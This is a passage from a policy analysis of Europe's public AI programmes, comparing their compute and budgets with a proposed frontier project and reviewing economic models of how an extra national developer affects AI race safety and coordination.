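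The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to Heise Online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. EuroHPC had 30,324 GPUs in January 2026 and expected another 27,104 soon, Axner (2026) reported, so 2.5% is roughly 760 to 1,440 GPUs. In a year, 1,400 modern GPUs each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would do about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, close to outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Training methods have improved a lot since then, so EUROPA's model should be much better than GPT-4. Domyn has already built a model with 355 billion parameters and can probably deliver what it promised. But Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so calling EUROPA's project "frontier" seems optimistic.

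The seven planned AI gigafactories are data centres, so they aren't meant to produce any particular model. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. The advertised investment is €30 billion, up to €10 billion of it public. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) found that the European Union had firmly committed only about €1 billion. The EU expects member states to match that, and the rest depends on a long-term EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. Open Future (2026) had warned in June that published figures for AI investment often mix money spent with money promised, as the gigafactory figures do.

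The bid deadline for one part of the tender has also slipped, from 12 November 2026 to 4 February 2027, because some governments had not finished their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

Mistral is a private French company founded in 2023, though French ministers treat it as a national asset. It builds large language models, many of them open-weight. The Next Web (2026) reported that Mistral planned to invest €1 billion in 2026, had a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, and planned a €1.2 billion data centre in Sweden. In the Associated Press article *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, McNeil (2026) judged that Mistral had not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek.

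### How far behind is Europe?

Good measurements of the gap between Mistral's best model and the frontier are hard to find, but a test of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, gives some idea of how a follower compares with the leaders. In July 2026, British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. If Mistral is also behind the Chinese developers, Europe's gap is probably wider than this one, although a hacking test is a narrow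 basis for comparison.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, down from 6–7% in early 2025. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* gives a 2025 estimate of about 75% for the American share. Some of Europe's 5% belongs to American companies that run data centres there.

The table compares the European efforts' chip counts with the number Leicht thinks a serious attempt at the frontier would need. It counts all chips equally, which overstates the capacity of the older public computers.

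| | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Grand Challenge prize | 760 to 1,440, for one year |
| EFAI | About 11,400, for five years |
| Mistral's site near Paris | 13,800 |
| One gigafactory | At least 75,000 or 100,000 |
| All seven gigafactories | At least 600,000 |
| Leicht's frontier project | About 3 million |

### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea's programme aims more openly to be a fast follower, staying a roughly steady distance behind the frontier. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models and gave them a target of 95% of the performance of the world's best. It reviews the teams about every six months and drops the weakest. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's biggest internet company, partly because Naver's model used a component from a Chinese one. European space ministers have rarely dropped a national champion in this way. But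 the Korean teams depend on American chips as much as Europeans do.

The United Arab Emirates has relied more on a deal with the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI agreed to use part of it. Emirati laboratories also release open-weight models. In 2025 they presented one of these, K2 Think, as a rival to much larger systems, but it was built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Emirates will have far more computing power than their size would suggest, but they need American export licences for the chips. The deal ties them more closely to their supplier, whereas an independence programme is meant to reduce the need for that supplier.

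### What reaching the frontier might cost

Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers could build a frontier developer for about $500 billion over four years. The likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join later. Leicht doesn't expect this to happen, and wrote the essay both to give a plan to readers who want one and to show why the idea is unrealistic.

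| Item | Cost over four years, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Computing to use before the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

More than half the money would go on about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Leicht based the number of chips on what one leading American developer had already scheduled. The project would serve few customers at first, so it could use a larger share of its chips for research. Each chip would cost $92,000 to $100,000, including its share of the building. The price is this high because an inexperienced buyer in a tight market would pay more than Amazon or Google.

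The second-largest item is $80 billion to limit political opposition, because the project would raise electricity demand and might alarm people who fear for their jobs. The money would go to energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and similar compensation. Leicht calls this "effectively a package of bribes". Some governments might have spent part of the money anyway.

The staff budget covers seven founders ($2.5 billion), about 150 senior researchers ($10 billion) and 3,000 other technical staff ($40 billion). Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they lose by leaving American companies. Pay has to be this high because the project needs people who have worked at a frontier developer and remember how things are done there. The $10 billion for senior researchers looks too large, because at the stated $5–8 million a year each, they would cost $3–5 billion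 over four years.

Until its own data centres were ready, the project would take over public supercomputers and rent any other computing capacity it could find. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single large cluster, so the $25 billion set aside for this would cover 20 months of one such contract. Another $25 billion would buy roughly half of the existing AI companies in these countries, including teams from firms such as Mistral. The last $3 billion is for AI agents that write code and run experiments. The project would have to buy these from the American companies it was trying to catch up with, which might refuse to sell.

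Leicht admits that the numbers could be off by a lot. The price of chips matters most. The gigafactories' advertised budget implies only about €50,000 ($57,000) per chip, which would reduce the total for Leicht's project to about $380 billion, but that price may be too low. Leicht's total also covers costs only until roughly when the model is ready, and governments would probably have to keep subsidising the developer while it looked for customers.

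Spread over four years, the $500 billion for Leicht's project is $125 billion a year, or about €110 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate. EFAI's €1 billion comes to about €200 million a year, so Leicht's project would cost about 550 times as much per year. If EFAI's computing time is on top of the €1 billion and worth €2 per chip-hour, the ratio is closer to 270.

The European Union budgeted €9 billion for Galileo and EGNOS for 2021 to 2027, or about €1.3 billion a year. Leicht's project would cost 85 times that annual budget, while EFAI costs less than a sixth of that budget. In about six weeks, Leicht's project would cost as much as Galileo did from 1994 to 2020. If the European Union paid for the project alone, it would cost roughly €245 per inhabitant a year, compared with nearly €3 for satellite navigation.

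Even that would be small by American standards. The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

### A CERN or an Airbus for AI?

People who want Europe to pool its efforts in AI tend to cite either CERN or Airbus. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member countries and mixes researchers of many nationalities in its teams, which CFG presents as a way to share resources fairly. Airbus began as a Franco-German project in 1970 and sells aircraft to airlines. Leicht proposes a similar company for AI, in which governments would take the early risk in return for shares. Governments could sell some of their shares if the company succeeded, but any that left early would lose its stake, which should discourage members from defecting.

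EFAI is much closer to CERN, and this keeps it cheap. CFG argues that a non-profit laboratory can take its time over reliability, while commercial developers are under pressure to release products. Work on reliability could be useful even if Europe never leads in frontier AI.

It works less well as protection against denial. An American developer can read EFAI's published results and test them on far more chips. Leicht doubts that a small laboratory would find a new approach before the big developers did, but accepts such bets as part of a wider portfolio. CFG itself proposed a laboratory that would handle security-sensitive work under careful supervision, which is hard to combine with open science.

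The Airbus comparison has a different weakness. Airbus did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003, but it had time to catch up because an airliner stays useful for decades. A national AI developer would have to catch up much faster because its product might be out of date within a year.

### A four-year slip

Ariane 6 was four years late, and the AI frontier could move a very long way in that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 13 times in four years, growing roughly 10,000-fold.

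In November 2026, the best public models could handle tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. After thirteen doublings, they would handle a task that takes one person more than 100 years of full-time work. A programme that aimed to match today's frontier and arrived four years late would produce models that can handle only a few days' work.

There are good reasons to doubt the trend will last that long. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the longest ones have checkable answers, which much real work lacks. Nobody can time people on tasks that take a century, so the measure will stop making sense well before the trend reaches them. Progress has also relied on spending that cannot keep growing at the same rate. If the cost of training a frontier model keeps rising 3.5-fold each year, a $1 billion model today would be followed in four years by a $150 billion one.

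The rate has changed. In March 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean seven doublings in four years, or a little over a 100-fold increase. The rate could also increase if AI takes over more of the research. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly 100, but even at the slowest, delay would do far more harm than it did to Galileo, because GPS improved only modestly while Europe was building a rival.

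Delay makes a programme's original target cheaper to reach. If the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. A late programme could therefore hit its target quite easily, but so could many other developers, and users would have little reason to choose its model. The model could still be a decent fallback for work that today's models already do well enough, such as routine translation.

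EFAI's launch has slipped by at least eight months, and the laboratory still hasn't opened. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks the leading models can complete doubled about twice in that time.

### Scattered sites, missing buyers and American chips

Europe's rockets and satellites became more expensive because governments wanted work for their own industries. Some of the AI programmes have avoided this. For example, the Commission held a competition for the Grand Challenge and gave the whole prize to one consortium. The gigafactories are more exposed to this pressure because 18 governments have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU (2026) also allows a single gigafactory to have sites in several countries.

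Spreading AI training across sites is a technical problem as well as a commercial one, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. For a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, sending a full set of updates over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes 64 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the chips exchange updates after every step, they spend most of their time waiting. If each site instead does 100 steps before the sites combine results, waiting takes up only about 6% of the time, although the model may learn less from each step.

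*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) describes this kind of training as promising for Europe, where no single site has enough power and the available chips are scattered. Such training might let Europe keep the political advantages of sharing out the work at a much lower cost than it paid for Ariane. But governments would still have to agree on which model to train, and the paper lists political coordination among the bottlenecks.

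The public contribution to the gigafactories is a promise to buy computing time. This is sensible, and closer to how NASA helped SpaceX than to the subsidy that covers Ariane's losses. But the gigafactories will need other customers to use the rest of their capacity. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that only leading AI developers generate the very large workloads that the gigafactories are meant to attract, and that Mistral was the only such developer in Europe. Mistral's Paris site, EFAI and the Grand Challenge winner together account for about 27,000 chips, less than 5% of what the seven gigafactories would have. The gigafactories could instead serve many smaller customers or rent capacity to American developers, but renting to Americans would do little for European independence, even if it covered the costs.

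SpaceX avoided this problem by using Starlink to create its own demand for launches. No European AI developer is close to doing the same, though Mistral might if its business grows quickly.

All these programmes will run largely on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. AMD is also a founding partner of EFAI, and Domyn works with Nvidia. Eighteen members of the European Parliament warned that the gigafactories could deepen Europe's dependence on American chips, The Next Web reported.

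This dependence is a little less dangerous than relying on a model that runs in the United States. Chips in a European data centre keep working if the supplier stops selling to Europe, much as a satellite launched on a foreign rocket stays in orbit. But chips soon become outdated, and a developer that can't buy the next generation will fall behind. Galileo's builders had a similar problem when Russia stopped launching their satellites, but they could turn to SpaceX. European AI developers would have more trouble replacing Nvidia, because its only comparable competitors are also American, or are Chinese companies that can't make enough chips for their own market.

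Leicht proposes that European governments deter an American chip embargo by threatening to restrict ASML's machines and other supplies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The threat would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby Washington on Europe's behalf. The plan might work, but Europe would be using up its best leverage to protect a project that might fail, when it could have used that leverage to demand access to American models.

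### Is a fast follower worth having?

Leicht thinks a national programme to build models just behind the frontier solves the wrong problem. A country with the second-best models is still at the mercy of the United States if the United States keeps the best ones to itself. As long as the United States sells access, the country can buy better models for less than it would cost to develop its own.

Keeping up with the leading developers may also become harder if they stop giving outsiders access to their best models. Developers that trail the leaders can study the leading models by using them, and can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. They can do neither without access. The leaders also use their own AI agents to speed up research, and followers will fall further behind if the best agents stay inside the company.

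The argument is strong if access is either reliable or permanently lost. The June order fits neither case, since foreign customers lost Fable 5 for nearly nineteen days and then got it back. A fallback is most useful during a temporary loss like this. Woodward and Rogoyski also favour a fallback, and their recommendations include pooled regional capability.

But a new European model would also have to be better than the fallbacks Europe already has. Suppose a country can get 100 units of value a year from the best foreign model, 60 from a domestic model that trails it, and 50 from an open-weight model it has downloaded for free. If the country loses access to the foreign model for a tenth of the year, the domestic model adds only one unit, because the country could have used the open-weight model instead. Without an open-weight model, the domestic model would add six.

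The case for a European fast follower therefore depends heavily on whether China keeps releasing good open-weight models and whether Europeans trust them. Woodward and Rogoyski say open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. If Beijing restricted new releases, Mistral would matter much more.

A fast follower might also give Europe more leverage in negotiations. Europe got a say over navigation signals once the Americans believed it would build Galileo. But Galileo's signals could interfere with an American military system, while a weaker European model wouldn't stop anyone from using Claude. The model would help Europe bargain only because American companies could lose business to it, which is probably why Leicht thinks fast followers weaken those companies' leverage just "a bit".

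Leicht does see other benefits in having national AI developers. A company can adapt its own country's model to sensitive data without showing the data to a foreign developer, and plenty of work doesn't need a frontier model. Leicht therefore supports encouraging such developers through ordinary economic policy, but not a huge public project to create one. That seems about right, because Mistral already has customers, and governments can help it by buying from it without paying to create a new company.

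### Access deals and adoption

For now, Leicht would rather see middle powers negotiate access, attract American investment and become good at using AI. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend basic security work, since most successful intrusions still exploit simple failings such as unpatched software.

Galileo's history offers some support for putting adoption first, because European companies could have earned most of their satellite navigation revenue with GPS alone. The same might be true of AI if several developers compete to supply similar models. If one developer gets far ahead, it could charge its customers high prices, whereas GPS is free to use.

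Much of the European money is already going towards using AI. In September 2026, 19 EU countries launched an industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion (Krempl, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, 2026). That is about ten times EFAI's budget. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, eight companies including Mistral, Airbus and BMW promised joint projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year (Euronews, *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit*, 2026). Galileo's early revenue forecasts are a reason to treat that figure with caution. The EU's envoy for industrial AI says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and wants simpler rules, faster certification and more investment (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

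But the more a company relies on a single American model, the more an interruption like the one in June would hurt it. Companies can reduce this risk by testing their products on a second model and keeping it ready to take over, which costs much less than training a model.

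## What one more developer does to an AI race

A country that trains its own frontier model gets most of the protection, but people everywhere could suffer if the extra competition makes developers less careful. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out when that would happen. Much of their work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

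In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone. The risk of disaster therefore depends only on the winner's safety level, and a winner with a level of 0.7 brings a 30% risk.

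A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### Two teams, then three

Suppose the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Two teams have each chosen a safety level of 0.5, and one considers cutting its level to 0.49. The cut would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth about 0.5 to the team, because the winner's AI works half the time, so the gain is 0.005. The cut would also make the team's AI one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the loss is also 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level, and the risk of disaster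 is 50%.

With a third team, the same cut still raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, so the gain is still 0.005. But each team now wins only a third of the time, so it loses only 0.0033 from the extra danger. All three teams keep cutting until their safety level is about 0.33, where the gain and the loss are equal again and the risk of disaster is 67%. In general, teams with no information choose a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1.

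The results also depend on what the teams know. The table gives the risk of disaster in two settings. When the maximum capability is 3, skill matters more in deciding who wins, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions.

| What each team knows | Maximum capability 1, enmity 1: two teams | Three teams | Maximum capability 3, enmity 0.5: two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
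| Nothing | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 75% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 15.7% | 22.3% |

A third team lowers the risk in only one row, where teams know their own capability but nobody else's, and only when skill matters a lot. In that case, strong teams choose complete safety and weak teams take risks. Adding a third team makes weak teams take more risks, but it also makes a strong team more likely to win, and the second effect is slightly larger.

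This exception probably doesn't apply to a national AI programme. In the model, the newcomer's capability is drawn from the same range as everyone else's, so it is as likely as any other team to be the strongest. But a programme that starts years behind is unlikely to be the strong winner that makes the race safer. AI developers also know a good deal about one another, because they publish test results and can try each other's products.

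### How close the newcomer gets

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster depends only on enmity and the gap between the top two. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, its score (capability minus safety level) would be 0.4, and the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.1. The runner-up would take that small chance of success because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. So the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up cannot overtake it even with no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

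A third team with a capability of 0.2 would change nothing, because the leader has no reason to worry about it. A third team with 0.7 would narrow the gap between the top two to 0.1 and raise the risk to 90%. The average risk in the table rises with a third team because a random newcomer's capability is sometimes near the top. A European developer that trailed both the American and the Chinese leaders would not change that gap between the top two.

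Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms go at full speed. If it is high, the follower still goes at full speed, but the leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

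In this model, only the most capable firm creates danger, so a third firm far behind the other two would add none. But a newcomer that was catching up quickly could shorten the time a leader is willing to wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures this time as the number of months a leader could pause and still be ahead. If a follower is six months behind and moves at half the leader's usual speed, the leader can pause for a year. A newcomer that needs three years to catch up doesn't change that, but one that needs six months cuts the possible pause in half.

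The newcomer may also take risks of its own. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, suggests that a state that is far behind, or not very hostile to the leader, will hold back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile state that is closer behind may neglect safety to get ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race and found that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in an experiment have much less to lose than a government, so this is only modest evidence about states. Europe is allied with one of the leaders and a long way behind, so by the model's reasoning it is one of the less worrying newcomers.

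### What newer models change

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead only improves a state's odds. When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions gains a state little, and both states stay careful. Knowing a rival's capability also becomes less dangerous, because a state can relax if the gap is large and has less to gain from taking risks if it is small.

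They also consider the case where the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, as it might if every developer's tests were dangerous. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If enmity is 1, both states' precautions matter equally and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

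This weakens the case that a distant follower is harmless. A follower that keeps going will eventually reach every level of capability that was dangerous when the leader reached it, and it may know less about safety when it does. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models equally capable developers during the period when AI takes over AI research. Delay gives safety research more time, but each developer also wants to get its reward sooner and beat the others to a commercial prize.

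| Developers | Computing used to improve capabilities | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other risks depend on it, so the direction of the change is more informative than the levels.

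In Gan's formula, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future rewards, set at 0.25%. κ, about 7.5%, measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, π is a half, so the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. It is 5.0% for two developers and 10.6% for four. The threshold rises because each developer counts only its own share of the danger, which shrinks as the field grows, and because it has more rivals to win the prize from.

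This calculation assumes that adding a developer doesn't add danger if everyone keeps to the same speed. Gan also tries assuming instead that each developer brings a fixed amount of danger. The threshold then falls slightly when a fourth developer joins, from 8.3% to 8.0%, so each one hurries a little less. The total risk still rises because there is one more dangerous project.

But a national programme would start behind the leaders. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A newcomer two years behind three evenly matched leaders would win the prize about 5% of the time, and each leader's chance would fall only from 33% to 32%. The leaders would therefore have little reason to speed up in response.

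*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the industry more dangerous, because the firms put more of those resources into speed. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even if they expect success to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

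In their model, a newcomer could help in some cases. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them work, a government-backed project that put safety before speed could make private rivals more cautious. A firm that convincingly promises to slow down can also lead its competitors to do so.

Gan is less optimistic about restraint by a single developer. When one developer slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is large enough compared with what each would have without winning it. With three developers the prize has to be more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times, so restraint is less likely to spread when there are more developers. A cautious public developer also has to be close to the frontier to influence the leaders, because a project that is years behind isn't why they are hurrying, but getting that close might itself have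 made them hurry.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that firms are more likely to release products too early when their technology is similar. Firms may also wait too long, to learn from a rival's experience. A European developer that copied American methods would make premature releases more likely, while one working on something different, as EFAI apparently plans to, would increase that risk less.

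Models of AI races between states usually have only two players. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the players are the United States and China, and each does best by sabotaging the other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that its two-player result would still hold if private developers and smaller states joined the race. These models explain why the two leaders might race, but they are a weak guide to how a middle power's entry would change the race.

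### Winner takes all?

In most of these models, coming first brings a large reward, but experts disagree about whether advanced AI will work like that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one group who expect the first state or company with superintelligent AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Another group expects AI to replace much human work without letting anyone dominate the world. If the second group is right, a developer can do well without coming first, and an extra competitor is less likely to provoke recklessness.

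In Gan's formula, the risk with three developers falls from 75% to 49% if arriving early improves a developer's odds only half as much as Gan first assumes. Halving the prize's share of what developers stand to gain has the same effect.

A newcomer that releases good open-weight models might shrink the prize, because customers won't pay much for a model only slightly better than one they can download. The leaders would then have less reason to hurry. But open releases could narrow the gap between the leaders and their rivals, who can study the open model and build on it, as the makers of K2 Think did. In the 2013 model of an AI race, a smaller gap between the top two makes the leader less careful.

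Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes its discoveries at once. Nobody can then get ahead, and the developers slow to the pace they would choose jointly, at which the risk is 6%. One open newcomer is far from this ideal, since the leaders would keep their research private. Releasing a model's parameters also reveals less than publishing the research behind it. Gan notes that real releases come late and that foreign rivals can use them too.

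An open-weight model that was worse than the existing ones would have little effect on the race in either direction, because developers near the frontier already have something better. Europe's open-weight models would affect the race only if they were among the best anyone could download, or if China stopped releasing its own.

### Chips, researchers and speeches

A new developer also needs chips and skilled people, and both are scarce. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe how a shortage leads to investment in new capacity, which arrives only after a delay. Until then, some of the chips a new buyer gets would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Their model has no measurements, so it can't show how large this effect would be. EFAI is too small for the leaders to notice, but a project on the scale Leicht describes could well raise chip prices for everyone and draw researchers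 away from American companies.

Another developer would not necessarily make the race more dangerous. If it took chips and researchers from the leaders, they would progress more slowly. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a small field, firms with more resources can be safer because they can put them into precautions as well as speed. Taking resources from the leaders could then increase the risk. In a crowded field, they find that firms with more resources can be less safe, so taking resources away could reduce the risk.

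Politicians and executives can also cite a foreign rival as a reason to hurry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that dropping safety rules makes a country more secure by keeping it ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that governments may put domestic AI before safety measures if they think other countries are not taking similar precautions.

Americans who make this argument can already point to China as a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advised Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project. President Trump boasted in 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others". A European developer would be among "all others", and would add little to the argument these Americans already make about China.

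A country can start racing against a rival that isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an older example from the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the United States quickly built its own. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A national programme that exaggerates its progress to impress voters could lead rivals to make a similar mistake, though probably on a smaller scale.

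### Could independence calm the race?

An independence programme might reduce the risk if it makes governments less afraid of losing, which corresponds to lower enmity in the 2013 model. With no information, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% risk of disaster, while three teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 33% risk. On these assumptions, adding a third team makes the race safer if it lowers enmity by more than a third.

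However, the model gives every team the same enmity, whereas a European fallback would mainly reassure Europeans, who aren't leading the race. It wouldn't reduce American fear of a Chinese victory or Chinese fear of an American one. Reassuring Europeans would matter more if a frightened Europe would otherwise make a desperate attempt to catch up, but EFAI's budget doesn't suggest such desperation.

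Reliable access could have the same calming effect without another developer. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both sides have enough reason to keep such a bargain without enforcement. Since June 2026, however, Europe hasn't been able to be sure that the United States would keep its side.

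### Did Europe make the United States hurry?

The history of space programmes gives a little evidence of how a leader reacts to a newcomer. If Lewis is right, the prospect of rival systems led the United States to end Selective Availability, its deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, sooner than it otherwise would have. The United States was not racing in this case, because the change improved GPS for civilians with little loss to the military.

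The case that Galileo sped up the modernisation of GPS itself is weaker. Hein's American colleague thought it had, but the first GPS III satellite was launched only at the very end of the period the Commission had expected. The programme might have moved even more slowly without Galileo. Russia and China were also building navigation systems in those years, so it would be hard to credit Europe even if GPS had improved faster.

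Ariane had a clearer effect on American prices than on American schedules. It seems to have helped keep Shuttle launch prices low, which could have added to the pressure to fly often, but that pressure existed before Ariane. The big change in American launch policy came in 1986, and the Challenger accident is enough to explain it.

The Soviet Union provoked a much stronger reaction. Before it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not treated the speed of the American satellite project as a priority. Afterwards, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he did. An American attempt failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit early the next year. The models would predict this difference in reactions, since the Soviet Union was an enemy and slightly ahead, while Europe was an ally and well behind. But Sputnik also showed that the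 Soviet Union could build powerful missiles, which was more frightening than anything about Galileo or Ariane.

The clearest sign of such a reaction in AI may be the American government's decision to lift its order against Anthropic's models. Some news outlets reported that fear of foreign rivals contributed to the decision. If so, the government lifted a security restriction partly because of developers that were still behind. This probably did little to reduce safety, and the government was more likely worried about Chinese rivals than European ones.

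## Safety coordination with more national developers

Developers racing each other can still agree to limit the danger, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were openly discussing how to do so. A new national developer would be one more party that has to agree. It might also win its government a place in the talks.

### More parties to an agreement

A safety agreement works only if every developer that could gain by breaking it accepts it and then keeps it. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement for a year, the chance that nobody breaks it is 81% with two developers, 66% with four and 53% with six. In practice, developers would watch one another, so a single breach could end the whole agreement.

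Someone has to check that national developers comply with safety rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) borrows ideas from nuclear inspections to describe how an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the developer's secrets. Each additional national developer would add data centres to audit, and another government would have to let the auditors in.

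Belfield thinks AI is well suited to this kind of control because so few companies matter. Regulators could concentrate on five to ten of them. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three firms, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. National programmes would add developers but not chip makers. European developers run largely on American chips, which would limit a European programme's independence but also let the United States hold it to an agreement by threatening its chip supply.

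Each additional developer also gives thieves another place to steal a model. If thieves have a 5% chance each year of copying a model from any one developer, the chance of at least one theft is 14% with three developers and 19% with four. A newcomer with weak security would add more risk than that. In 2024, Belfield wrote, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. But a thief who wanted a frontier model would gain little by stealing one that was two years old.

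Anyone can download an open-weight model without having to steal it. The EUROPA consortium has promised to release its model, and EFAI, the new European laboratory, is committed to open science. An agreement not to release models above some level of capability would conflict with those commitments if the two programmes reached that level. At present they are more likely to release models weaker than the ones people can already download.

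### A seat at the table

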